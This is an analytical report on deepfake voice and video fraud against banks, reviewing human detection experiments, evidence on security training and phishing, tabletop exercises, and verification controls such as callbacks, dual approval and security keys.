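Pindrop's press release gives a newer figure of the same kind, a 1,680% rise in AI-driven attacks in the company's data from the last quarter of 2024 through June 2026, to almost 18 times the original level. That period overlaps with Gartner's two surveys, which found no rise in the share of organizations affected. Pindrop adds that these attacks are growing eight times as fast as traditional ones. If that compares the percentage increases, traditional attacks roughly tripled, perhaps partly because Pindrop analyzed more calls.

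A simple calculation shows how far such growth rates are from Gartner's results. Suppose attempts reach organizations at random, with an average of *m* per organization per year. The share with at least one attempt is then

1 − e^(−m)

Gartner's lower figure for audio calls in 2025, a share of 43%, corresponds to an average of 0.56 attempts. Twentyfold growth over three years is growth by a factor of about 2.7 each year. One more year at that pace would raise the average to about 1.5 and the share to 78%, but Gartner found 41%.

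Attackers don't choose targets at random. If they mostly return to the same organizations, attempts can grow much faster than the share of organizations affected. But fake calls to employees could have grown at Barr's rate between Gartner's two surveys only if almost all of the additional calls went to organizations that were already targets.

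## How well people detect cloned voices and faked video

Tandem asked respondents how much they trusted their colleagues to detect AI-driven threats, but it didn't test the colleagues. The 8% figure therefore reflects respondents' opinions of their colleagues' ability, which could be too high or too low.

ITPro's *Financial services workers are facing a wave of deepfake scams* reports similar doubts among finance workers in 2024. Respondents to a survey by the finance-software company Medius had little faith in their colleagues' ability to identify a deepfake fraud attempt. Yet eight in ten said they would make a payment if a senior figure such as the chief executive called and asked for it.

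Whether such doubts are justified depends on experiments in which people judge recordings and the researchers know the right answers.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In most of these experiments, participants hear or watch a series of clips, usually half genuine and half fake, and label each one. Someone who guesses gets 50% right on average (the chance level).

Accuracy is the share of all clips that people label correctly. The hit rate is the share of fakes that they call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine clips that they call fake. When half the clips are fake,

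accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes a listener makes. A listener who calls every voice genuine would let every fraudster through, and one who calls every voice fake would never make a payment, but both score 50% on a test where half the voices are fake. On the same test, an accuracy of 65% could mean that someone catches 90% of fakes but suspects 60% of genuine callers, or that they catch 40% of fakes and suspect 10% of genuine callers.

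Some researchers therefore report a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which separates the ability to tell two kinds of clip apart from a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people label fake clips as fake no more often than they do genuine ones.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. They played single clips, mostly a few seconds long, to 300 listeners, who judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the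 clones.

Barrington and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to impersonation. A separate group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They weren't told that some voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For clips of two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners weren't simply answering "same person" to every pair.

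Farid has a commercial interest in the subject. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, he co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops techniques for detecting AI-generated content.

Listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments run in October 2024 with 50 British listeners each. The researchers also used ElevenLabs, and made each clone from about four minutes of recordings. In the experiment that compared only clones with real voices, listeners correctly identified 42% of the clones and 62% of the real voices, for an accuracy of 52%. Their average d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.10, too close to zero to rule out guessing.

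Editing probably explains much of the difference between the two teams' results. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every clip, avoided human recordings with reading mistakes, and regenerated clones that had audible faults. Barrington and colleagues left such details in. Every listener in their study correctly classified the same six recordings, all real voices with audible background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". A fraudster can edit a voicemail the way Lavan's team edited its clips, but can't regenerate a sentence during a live call.

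Lavan and colleagues also found that people judge a real voice differently depending on which fakes they hear alongside it. Listeners labeled 81% of the human recordings as human when the fakes were generic AI voices, not modeled on any particular person. A second group, which heard clones instead, labeled only 62% of the same recordings as human. The more convincing fakes may have made these listeners doubt their judgment. A third group, which heard both kinds of fake, labeled 72% of the human recordings as human but recognized only 30% of the clones as fake.

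The influence of surrounding fakes matters for the largest listening test, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). An online game collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on speech from 138 AI systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game. But they recognized only 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech.

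The rise in false alarms may also be due to differences between the two games. The 2021 game used 13 older systems, and the 2026 game used newer ones and different genuine recordings. If convincing fakes make people doubt the real voices they hear in the same session, false alarms would rise even if attitudes outside the game had not changed. The players were also volunteers and tended to be young.

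The average detection rate for fakes was steady, but rates differed widely between systems. Players caught 76.8% of fakes from one family of newer systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The latter figure almost exactly matches Barrington and colleagues' result. Müller works partly for Resemble AI, whose synthetic speech was in the test.

Some older experiments gave higher scores. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large 2023 test in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes. Barrington and colleagues point out that this test used one speaker per language and no state-of-the-art commercial clones. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 audio experiments and lists five with accuracies between 60% and 80% and six with lower ones.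 Many of the 12 used fakes from public collections released between 2017 and 2021. The tests on commercial clones are the better guide for a bank worried about fraud in 2026, though even those clones are about two years old.

### Faked video

Recent video experiments also vary a great deal. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two research collections, FakeAVCeleb and the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC). On first viewing, participants correctly judged 63.3% of the FakeAVCeleb videos and 59.5% of the DFDC videos. They missed about half of the fakes, even though both collections are several years old.

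Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) did better. They caught 282 of 390 fakes and wrongly suspected 82 of 390 real videos. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes a smaller test in which 24 people saw a name and judged whether the speaker in the video was that person. They were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% of the time on fakes.

These papers use terms differently, which can mislead readers who compare their error rates. Hashmi and colleagues use "false positive" for a real video that someone calls fake, while *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* uses it for a fake that someone accepts as real. Lavan and colleagues count a "hit" when a listener recognizes a human voice as human. The table presents five of the results in comparable terms.

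| Test | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine clips wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial voice clones | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Commercial voice clones, edited | 42% | 38% |
| Müller and Choong | AI voices from 138 systems | 71% | 36% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Older video: FakeAVCeleb / DFDC | 51% / 47% | 24% / 28% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video | 72% | 21% |

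The voice and video fakes also differ in age and quality, so the results don't show that video is easier to judge than voice. The results also come from recorded clips, not live video calls.

### What the pooled results mean

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the most comprehensive summary of earlier work. It combines results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants and finds an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. Accuracy was 62.1% for audio and 57.3% for video. Because the confidence intervals for all three figures include 50%, Diel and colleagues conclude that people don't do significantly better than chance.

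That title overstates the evidence, because failing to rule out guessing isn't the same as showing that people guess. The interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, so listeners could be usually fooled or usually right. The interval is based on only eight results, which seem to have varied widely.

In a later analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures and found an accuracy of 56.1%. This is barely higher than Diel and colleagues' figure, but Stockner and colleagues concluded that people do perform above chance. With accuracy this close to chance, the conclusion depends heavily on how precise the estimate is.

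Diel and colleagues also report a detection rate of 39%, which they derive from odds of 0.64 (0.64 / 1.64 = 0.39). This can be consistent with an accuracy of 55.5% if people mostly answer "real". For example, someone who catches 39% of fakes and recognizes 72% of genuine items is right 55.5% of the time when half the items are fake. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from partly different sets of results. For a bank, the detection rate is more relevant to the risk of paying a fraudster.

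### Tests that report perfect scores

The best-known figure on human detection, 0.1%, comes from iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks. Its *Most Consumers Can’t Identify AI-Generated Fakes; Take the Deepfake Detection Test* (2025) describes a test of 2,000 British and American consumers, who knew to look for fakes among a series of images and videos.

The 0.1% figure counts only the participants who got every item right, about two people. Someone who made one mistake was grouped with anyone who got everything wrong. iProov's announcement doesn't give the average score or the number of items, so readers can infer very little about ability from the figure. If everyone guessed, about 0.1% would get a perfect score on a 10-item test. The same share would get a perfect score on a test of about 19 items if everyone had a 70% chance of being right on each, or about 31 items if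 the chance was 80%.

iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, left out the condition altogether, saying that "just 0.1% of people could accurately identify the deepfakes". The figure reached US bankers the same day through ABA Banking Journal's *Study finds most people can’t spot deepfakes* (2025). The article does explain that the 0.1% identified everything correctly, but it opens by saying that the vast majority couldn't distinguish real content from deepfakes, which doesn't follow.

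In a March 2026 test by the British consumer organization Which?, 514 adults each watched three videos from a set of two real and two fake ones. Which? emphasizes that 70% misjudged at least one video. About 41% got two right, 21% got one, 8% got none and the remaining 30% got all three, so about 64% of answers were correct on average. That is much better than the headline suggests, although four videos are too few to support a general conclusion.

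Veriff's *Most Americans can’t tell a deepfake from reality* (2026), from another company that sells identity checks, found that people detect fakes poorly, but it understates their performance by calling it "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing". In February 2026, 1,000 US adults judged eight real and eight fake visuals and averaged 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. If the scale is linear, that is an accuracy of about 53.5%, and with some 16,000 judgments, luck would rarely move the average by more than 0.02. In Veriff's breakdown, 56% of participants scored above chance and 30% below it.

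### When nearly every request is genuine

In most experiments half the clips are fake. At a bank, nearly every request is genuine, and this changes what a suspicion is worth.

Suppose employees receive 10,000 requests, of which 10 are fake, and they catch 80% of the fakes and wrongly flag 10% of the genuine requests. That is better than participants did in any of the experiments in the table above. The employees would flag 8 fakes and 999 genuine requests, so fewer than 1% of the 1,007 flagged requests would be fake.

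In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are fake, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine requests flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 61% | 33% | 6 | 3,257 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 8 | 8 | 50% |

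The second row uses Barrington and colleagues' results. In their experiment, half the clips were fake, and listeners who judged a clip to be fake were right about 65% of the time. If this bank's employees were equally good at detecting fakes, only 0.2% of the requests they suspected would be fake. To raise that share to half, they would have to wrongly suspect fewer than one in a thousand genuine requests.

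Whether 999 false alarms are a problem depends on how employees respond. If they make a two-minute callback each time, the callbacks take about 33 hours in total, a small amount of work to stop eight large frauds. If they refuse the requests or accuse the callers, the bank will offend hundreds of real customers and executives. Employees whose suspicions are nearly always wrong may also stop acting on them.

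In the same example, 8,993 requests go unflagged, and two of them are fake. An unflagged request is therefore less likely than average to be fake, but either of those two could lead to another $25 million transfer.

### From a recorded clip to a work call

Participants in an experiment suspect a third of all callers partly because they know that many of the clips are fake. No payments clerk suspects that many, because a clerk expects callers to be genuine and needs a stronger reason to doubt them. Clerks should therefore have both a lower false-alarm rate and a lower hit rate than the participants, so neither figure applies directly to a bank.

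Other differences make a cloned voice harder to detect on a work call than in an experiment. Participants only have to judge the voice, and Barrington and colleagues think that less attentive people are more likely to be fooled. Gohsen and colleagues tested mild distraction with 30 listeners, who heard real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task. The distraction did not generally lower accuracy, but the listeners knew they were looking for fakes, and a memory task does not reproduce the pressure of an urgent payment request from a chief executive. Barrington and colleagues also played high-quality audio, which gives listeners more clues than a phone line does.

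An employee also has advantages that participants lack. One is knowing the caller, though this may help less than people expect, because a clone is made to resemble the voice the listener knows. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment with a clone of a university professor whose voice the participants knew. The participants recognized the clone as fake only 37% of the time. That is a poor result, although 50% isn't the right comparison because they could choose among five answers, including "no idea". At Fideuram, recognizing the lawyer's voice made the fraud more convincing.

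Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, which may make a cloned voice easier to detect. In their follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. Longer clips were also somewhat easier to judge. The evidence is weak because the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of length from that of scripting. The cloned versions of the unscripted clips were also generated from transcripts of what the real speakers had said spontaneously. A fraudster who talks normally while software converts the voice would produce natural pauses and hesitations, so the advice may not work as well against that method.

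An employee's biggest advantage over the participants in these experiments is probably context. The employee knows whether the chief financial officer usually calls about payments, whether the supplier exists and whether the amount makes sense. Participants judging a sentence about rainbows in Lavan and colleagues' experiments had no such context. Even so, the video at Arup overcame the employee's initial doubts. The experiments measure only whether people can detect a fake from the voice or video itself. None of them gave participants a request to evaluate, so they don't show how often context prevents fraud at a bank.

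### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

People usually overestimate how well they do on these tests. Hashmi and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 78% for the first set of videos and 77% for the second, but their accuracy was 66% and 64%.

Overconfidence is more of a problem because the most confident people were not reliably the most accurate, so a bank cannot simply rely on them. For the FakeAVCeleb videos, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.36, so confidence accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. For the DFDC videos, the correlation was 0.09, not clearly different from zero.

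People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are looking at a fake. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were almost equally confident about real videos and deepfakes, although they were less accurate on the deepfakes. iProov similarly reports confidence of over 60% whether or not the answers were correct.

Veriff found that more confident Americans were only slightly better at spotting deepfakes. In *Britons no better than Americans at spotting deepfakes*, Tarre (2026) reports that 44% of Veriff's British participants were confident that they could spot them. Nearly 29% of this confident group scored below chance, compared with 32% of all British participants. An employee's assurance that a caller "definitely sounded like her" is therefore weak evidence that the caller was genuine.

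All of these results concern people's confidence in themselves, while Tandem asked about confidence in employees. People who overrate their own ability to recognize a cloned voice may be more realistic about their colleagues' ability. The Medius survey is weak evidence of this, as its respondents doubted their colleagues but would themselves make a payment if a senior figure told them to.

Judging by these tests, low confidence is accurate. Listeners caught between 30% and 61% of good commercial clones when they knew to expect fakes, and there is no obvious reason why bank employees would do better. "Moderate" confidence, which many of Tandem's respondents may have chosen, is defensible if they were thinking of everything an employee can notice about a request, but generous if they meant the voice alone. The high confidence of about seven respondents is the hardest to justify, unless their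 institutions had tested employees with simulated calls and counted how many they caught.

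## What training and exercises change

Tandem suggests that confidence in employees may be low partly because most organizations haven't tested their response. It recommends regular simulations, tabletop exercises and training on realistic attacks.

The poll can't show whether training or exercises work. Only about seven people had high confidence, so comparing institutions that had run exercises with those that hadn't would reveal little. Even if most of the seven came from institutions that had run exercises, those institutions might have had better staff to begin with.

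Tandem also warns that untested confidence "may be misplaced", which implies that testing will sometimes lower it. A bank whose employees fail half of its simulated calls has learned something useful, but its security officer will probably report less confidence in the next poll.

Training can teach employees to spot flaws in a fake, to notice a suspicious request, or to follow a procedure whether or not they trust the caller. Researchers have tested the first two much more thoroughly than the third.

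### Spotting flaws in a fake

Short lessons help people recognize AI-generated pictures, at least for a while. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five lessons or to a control group. Everyone then judged ten fake and five real images. Written tips about typical errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised detection of fakes by 7.5 percentage points over the control group. Adding an example picture to each tip increased the gain to 13 points. The lessons didn't make people more suspicious of real pictures. The gains had disappeared when participants judged a new set of images two weeks later.

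*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes a smaller randomized experiment with 184 people. The group given a short training session was 2.8 points more accurate than the control group. The training seemed to help participants recognize synthetic faces but made them worse at recognizing real ones.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found gains that lasted much longer. They tested 524 people before and after a lesson, each on faces from one of five image generators. Some had a general lesson, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five generators. Others had a shorter lesson about only the generator used in their test. The table gives average accuracy when participants judged one picture at a time.

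| Generator | General lesson, before and after | Specific lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general lesson barely changed accuracy on pictures from GPT-5, the newest of the five generators, and lowered it on pictures from Stable Diffusion. For three of the generators, including GPT-5, it also led participants to call more real photographs fake. The specific lessons worked better, but the general lesson is closer to what an awareness course can offer, because a bank employee doesn't know which software a fraudster has used.

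Five months later, 342 of the participants returned, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. This is hard to reconcile with the two-week result in Geissler and colleagues' experiment. Practice questions may have helped participants retain the lesson, and each participant dealt with only one generator. But Guo and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from taking the test repeatedly, and their main follow-up reused pictures that participants had already judged. Geissler and colleagues' design is more trustworthy, though it tested a more limited lesson.

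Experiments on still pictures are most relevant to employees who review the photographs in account applications. There is less evidence about training for video and voice. Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after each video and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on the other, to about 68% on both. The researchers didn't test participants on new videos, so we can't tell whether they had learned anything about deepfakes in general.

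In Müller and Choong's listening game, which also reveals the answer after each clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), which covers the earlier version of the game, reports a rise from 67% to 80% after ten rounds. Practice seems to help less with newer voices, but the 2021 figure includes only people who played at least 20 rounds, who may have been unusually keen.

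Training can also raise people's confidence. *Toward Transdisciplinary Approaches to Audio Deepfake Discernment* (2024) mentions pilot studies in which students learned to listen for specific features of spoken English and became more confident that they could spot deepfakes. A bank that ran such a course and then repeated Tandem's question might get a better answer even if its employees detected no more fakes than before.

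None of these experiments trained people on one generation of fakes and tested them on the next. An employee who takes a course once a year has to apply what it taught to newer fakes, and the memory aids in Tandem's slides work only if employees can do this.

### Noticing a suspicious request

An urgent, secret or unusual request can also make an employee suspicious. The best evidence on whether training improves this judgment comes from phishing emails, because an employer can send the same fake message to thousands of people and count how many click.

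Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Employees received one simulated phishing email a month. Those in four randomly chosen groups saw a lesson if they clicked the link, while those in a control group saw an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

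The wording of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Without a control group, an employer could easily mistake a drop in clicks caused by less convincing emails for an effect of training.

Suppose an email fools 10% of untrained employees and 8.3% of trained ones, and a criminal sends it to ten people who decide independently. The chance that it fools at least one of them is 65% if they are untrained and 58% if they are trained.

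Employees ended more than half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful. Completing several static lessons was associated with a higher risk of failing.

Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken their mandatory annual security course and whether they clicked. This is evidence against the course having a benefit that fades over the year, but it doesn't rule out a lasting benefit, because most of the employees compared had taken the course at some point.

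Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a similar experiment with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. One group had a lecture and a quiz, another also had interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until afterward. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked in the phishing email or reported it. But the control group had only 462 people, so chance alone could shift the comparison by nearly three percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego.

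A phone call puts more pressure on an employee than an email. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that someone in a live conversation feels pushed to answer without time to think. They warned 186 university participants to expect a scam call within three months, and many still fell for it.

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested whether a leaflet would help people resist phone scams. Students phoned 48 researchers at a Dutch university, falsely told them that their computers were sending spam, and asked them to install a program. Some of the staff had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

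| Group | People called | Installed the program |
|---|---|---|
| No leaflet, or didn't remember one | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| Leaflet one week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Leaflet two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The results suggest that the leaflet had a large effect after one week and none after two, but each leaflet group had only 11 people. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who couldn't recall the leaflet as untrained, which moved the least attentive recipients into the comparison group and probably exaggerated the leaflet's effect. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the fading is more believable because Geissler and colleagues also found it over two weeks in a much larger experiment.

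The fading of training's effects partly supports Tandem's recommendation to repeat it. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a guide from a British center for security research, also says that one round of training is not enough, but it warns that repeating the same message is ineffective. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which employees who received only emails warning of consequences for future failures did as well as those who received training. Short, varied reminders may therefore achieve most of what a course does.

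### Following a procedure

An employee who follows a procedure doesn't have to judge the voice or the story. Poireault reports that Gartner now advises companies to stop teaching employees to "spot the fake" and to make verification the standard for consequential requests. Some indirect evidence supports this advice.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one simulated email were more likely to click on the next. Most of this was because some people are always more prone to click, but clicking and seeing a lesson seemed to add 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points to the risk of clicking again.

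The added risk largely disappeared when the training page explicitly urged employees to report suspicious messages, or when it drew on emotion or simple rules of thumb. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased repeat clicking. This supports teaching people what to do over what to look for. However, the university didn't assign the pages at random, and each campaign had its own email and page, so Hydari and colleagues had at most 17 pages to compare.

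Clear rules also seem to help on the phone. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an AI system built to make scam calls and tested on volunteers playing a role in a staged scenario. The more explicit the instructions about protecting information, the fewer volunteers disclosed it, but some did even with the clearest instructions. The volunteers had nothing of their own at stake and no real boss waiting for an answer.

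No published trial appears to have taught some bank employees to verify payment requests, left others untrained, and then called both groups with a cloned voice. Verification training therefore has the least direct evidence behind it of any kind of training, although it makes the most sense against deepfakes.

### What click rates leave out

People who favor training can reasonably argue that clicking a phishing link is a careless act that takes a second, while a wire transfer takes several steps and often several people. Even if training barely changes how many employees click, it might make them quicker to report an attack or more willing to question a superior.

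Reporting can protect people who didn't notice anything wrong. In 36% to 55% of the simulated campaigns at the financial technology firm, someone reported the email before anyone else clicked on it. A security team that acts on the first report could then remove the message from every inbox. But Rozema and Davis found that training didn't significantly increase the share of campaigns reported before the first click or make reports faster. Earlier results from the same project, presented in *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), had shown 37% more reporting after interactive training than in the control group, but the full study didn't confirm that gain.

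Hydari and colleagues found that after clicking on a simulated email and seeing a lesson, employees were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next one. The effect is small, but employees reported only 5.6% of the simulated emails overall.

Early reports help less against a deepfake aimed at one person, such as a cloned-voice call to a single payments clerk, because no colleague can raise the alarm first. Early reports are more useful when a criminal tries several employees, as may have happened at Arup, where police said other staff had also been told to attend the meeting.

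Willingness to challenge a superior would probably matter most at a bank, but researchers have hardly measured it. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* comes closest, although a stranger who claims authority is much easier to refuse than a chief executive whose voice the employee knows. Thirty-one people visited 118 employees and asked for their office keys, half of them claiming authority. A random half of the employees had been warned about such tricks beforehand, and Bullée and colleagues report that the warning significantly reduced the number who complied.

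Tandem also recommends a culture in which employees can report an attack without shame. This advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow. An employee who fears ridicule may wait an hour to report a suspicious transfer, and by then the money may be in another country.

### A tabletop exercise, step by step

A tabletop exercise takes an hour or two and needs no technology. A facilitator reads out an imagined attack in stages, and at each stage the participants explain what they would do. For a payment fraud, they might include someone from payments, a senior manager, and staff from security, compliance and communications. An invented example could run like this:

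1. **10:05.** An email in the chief financial officer's name tells the payments supervisor to expect a confidential acquisition. The facilitator asks who would see the email and whether anyone would report it.
2. **10:20.** The "chief financial officer" calls, in a voice the supervisor knows, and wants $2.4 million sent by 11:00. The supervisor explains what happens next and which written rule applies.
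3. **10:30.** The supervisor tries to confirm the request by callback, but the real officer is on a flight and doesn't answer. The group decides whether anyone else may approve the payment or whether it has to wait.
4. **11:40.** The facilitator announces that a colleague released the wire anyway. Someone must now contact the receiving bank and try to recall the money. The group finds out whether anyone has the right phone number and the authority to use it.
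5. **12:00.** Security staff say how they would preserve the emails and call records and check whether other employees received similar calls. Compliance staff decide whether to file a SAR and whom else to notify.
6. **Debrief.** The group lists every question that nobody could answer, and gives each one to a named person with a deadline.

The third and fourth steps are probably the most valuable. Many procedures fail when the one person who can confirm a request is unavailable, and an exercise lets an institution discover this before a fraud occurs.

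Tandem says that such exercises uncover gaps in procedures, communication and coordination, but it offers no measurements. There seems to be no controlled study of whether institutions that hold deepfake tabletop exercises lose less money or respond faster. An hour-long exercise is still worthwhile if it reveals an obvious problem, such as a missing phone number, and someone fixes it.

A tabletop exercise is much weaker evidence than a simulated call about how employees would behave. The participants know the attack is imaginary, have time to think, and tend to describe what the rules require. The clerk who would take the real call may not be in the room. In a simulated call, the clerk has to act, and the bank can record whether the clerk verified the request, how long the clerk took to report it, and whether the payment went through.

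To learn whether training had reduced failures, the bank would have to call untrained employees as well. Reliably detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 20% would take about 80 people in each group. Many community banks have too few employees who handle payments, but several banks could pool their results through a shared training provider such as Tandem.

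## Checks that work when nobody spots the fake

Even a payments clerk who is fooled by a cloned voice can stop the fraud if the payment depends on something besides the voice. Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that seeing or hearing someone no longer proves who they are. A bank therefore needs to confirm a request with something a fraudster can't produce from recordings and AI software. For example, the person making the request could answer a call to a number the bank already has or use a physical security key. Asking for a customer's date of birth or Social Security number is not a reliable check, because criminals can buy such details after a data breach and have the clone read them out.

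The most detailed industry guidance is *Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication*, which the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, published in February 2026. The bankers' association and the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, led the work over 18 months. More than 130 experts contributed to the paper and a companion for policymakers, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*. The paper identifies ten kinds of attack and the tools to counter each. It also has a "maturity model", a series of steps for institutions at different levels, because small ones often lack the money and expertise to do everything at once.

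The Council groups the threats into deepfake impersonation, synthetic identities, and AI agents that attack accounts automatically. It recommends combining defenses because there is "no single solution", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance*.

### One wire request, four checks

In an invented example, a payments clerk at a bank gets a call in the voice of the bank's chief financial officer at 3:40 on a Friday afternoon. The caller wants $480,000 wired to a new supplier before the 5:00 cutoff. While they are talking, an email arrives with the account details and a phone number. The clerk recognizes the voice and does not doubt it.

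Under a callback rule, the clerk hangs up and dials the officer's number from the staff directory. The real officer answers and knows nothing about a supplier. This works however good the clone is, because the fraudster controls the incoming call but not the officer's phone.

The easiest mistake in a callback is to dial the number in the email, which the fraudster will answer in the same voice. Caller ID can't replace the callback, because fraudsters can make a call appear to come from any number. Benda cites a survey of 14 large banks, two of which reported that 40% of the calls appearing to come from their own numbers were fake. A number on file is also only as safe as the process for changing it. The rule fails if the clerk makes an exception for executives, whom fraudsters most like to imitate.

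A callback confirms who made a request, but not that the request is sound. At Fideuram, the chairman did ask for the transfers, so he would have confirmed them if someone had called him back. When money is going to a new or changed account, someone should also call the payee on a number that didn't come with the request.

A second approver makes fraud harder because two people have to release the wire. If each would let a fake through one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so one time in a hundred. But an approver who asks the clerk "Did you talk to her?" and hears "Yes, just now" has learned only that the clerk believes the story. If that answer persuades the approver half the time, one fake in twenty gets through. The approver should therefore confirm the request without relying on the clerk's account of the call.

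Criminals can also turn off the requirement for a second approval. Hegira Health, a business customer of Fifth Third Bank, alleged that an impostor posing as one of the bank's fraud prevention officers obtained Hegira's login details and administrative access in May 2025. Someone then changed Hegira's wire settings from two approvals to one, and the bank processed 14 wires worth about $2.09 million, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026). Changing that setting should also require two people.

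A payment limit and a delay work together. Suppose the clerk can send no more than $100,000 on a phone request alone, and anything larger to a new payee waits until the next business day. The $480,000 stays in the bank over the weekend, and the real officer may see it in Monday's queue. The delay matters because fraudsters depend on speed. The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* reports that some executive impersonations lead to a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of the first contact.

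A limit on single payments fails if the caller asks for five wires of $96,000, so the limit has to apply to the total sent to a payee or requested by one person. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the request. It is also weaker against patient criminals, since a deception can last for days, as it did at Arup, where it went on for about a week.

The fourth check requires the officer to enter or approve the payment in a separate system, where she signs in with a security key or a passkey. Both rely on a secret cryptographic key stored on a device. The device uses the key to answer a challenge from the real system without revealing the key. Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) points out that even a perfect imitation of her voice does not help produce that answer.

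Sign-in codes sent by text message and "approve" prompts on a phone give less protection, because a caller can persuade someone to read out the code or tap "approve". Help Net Security describes both methods as phishable. The separate system also has to be one the fraudster isn't already using, so replying to the WhatsApp account that arranged a phone call doesn't confirm that the call is genuine.

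I would guess the check fails most often when someone offers a way around it. The caller says she is locked out and asks the clerk to enter the payment manually, and a helpful clerk with the right permissions does so. The system should make that impossible for a payment of this size. Even a genuine approval shows only that it came from the officer's device, and the officer may have been deceived by a fake supplier.

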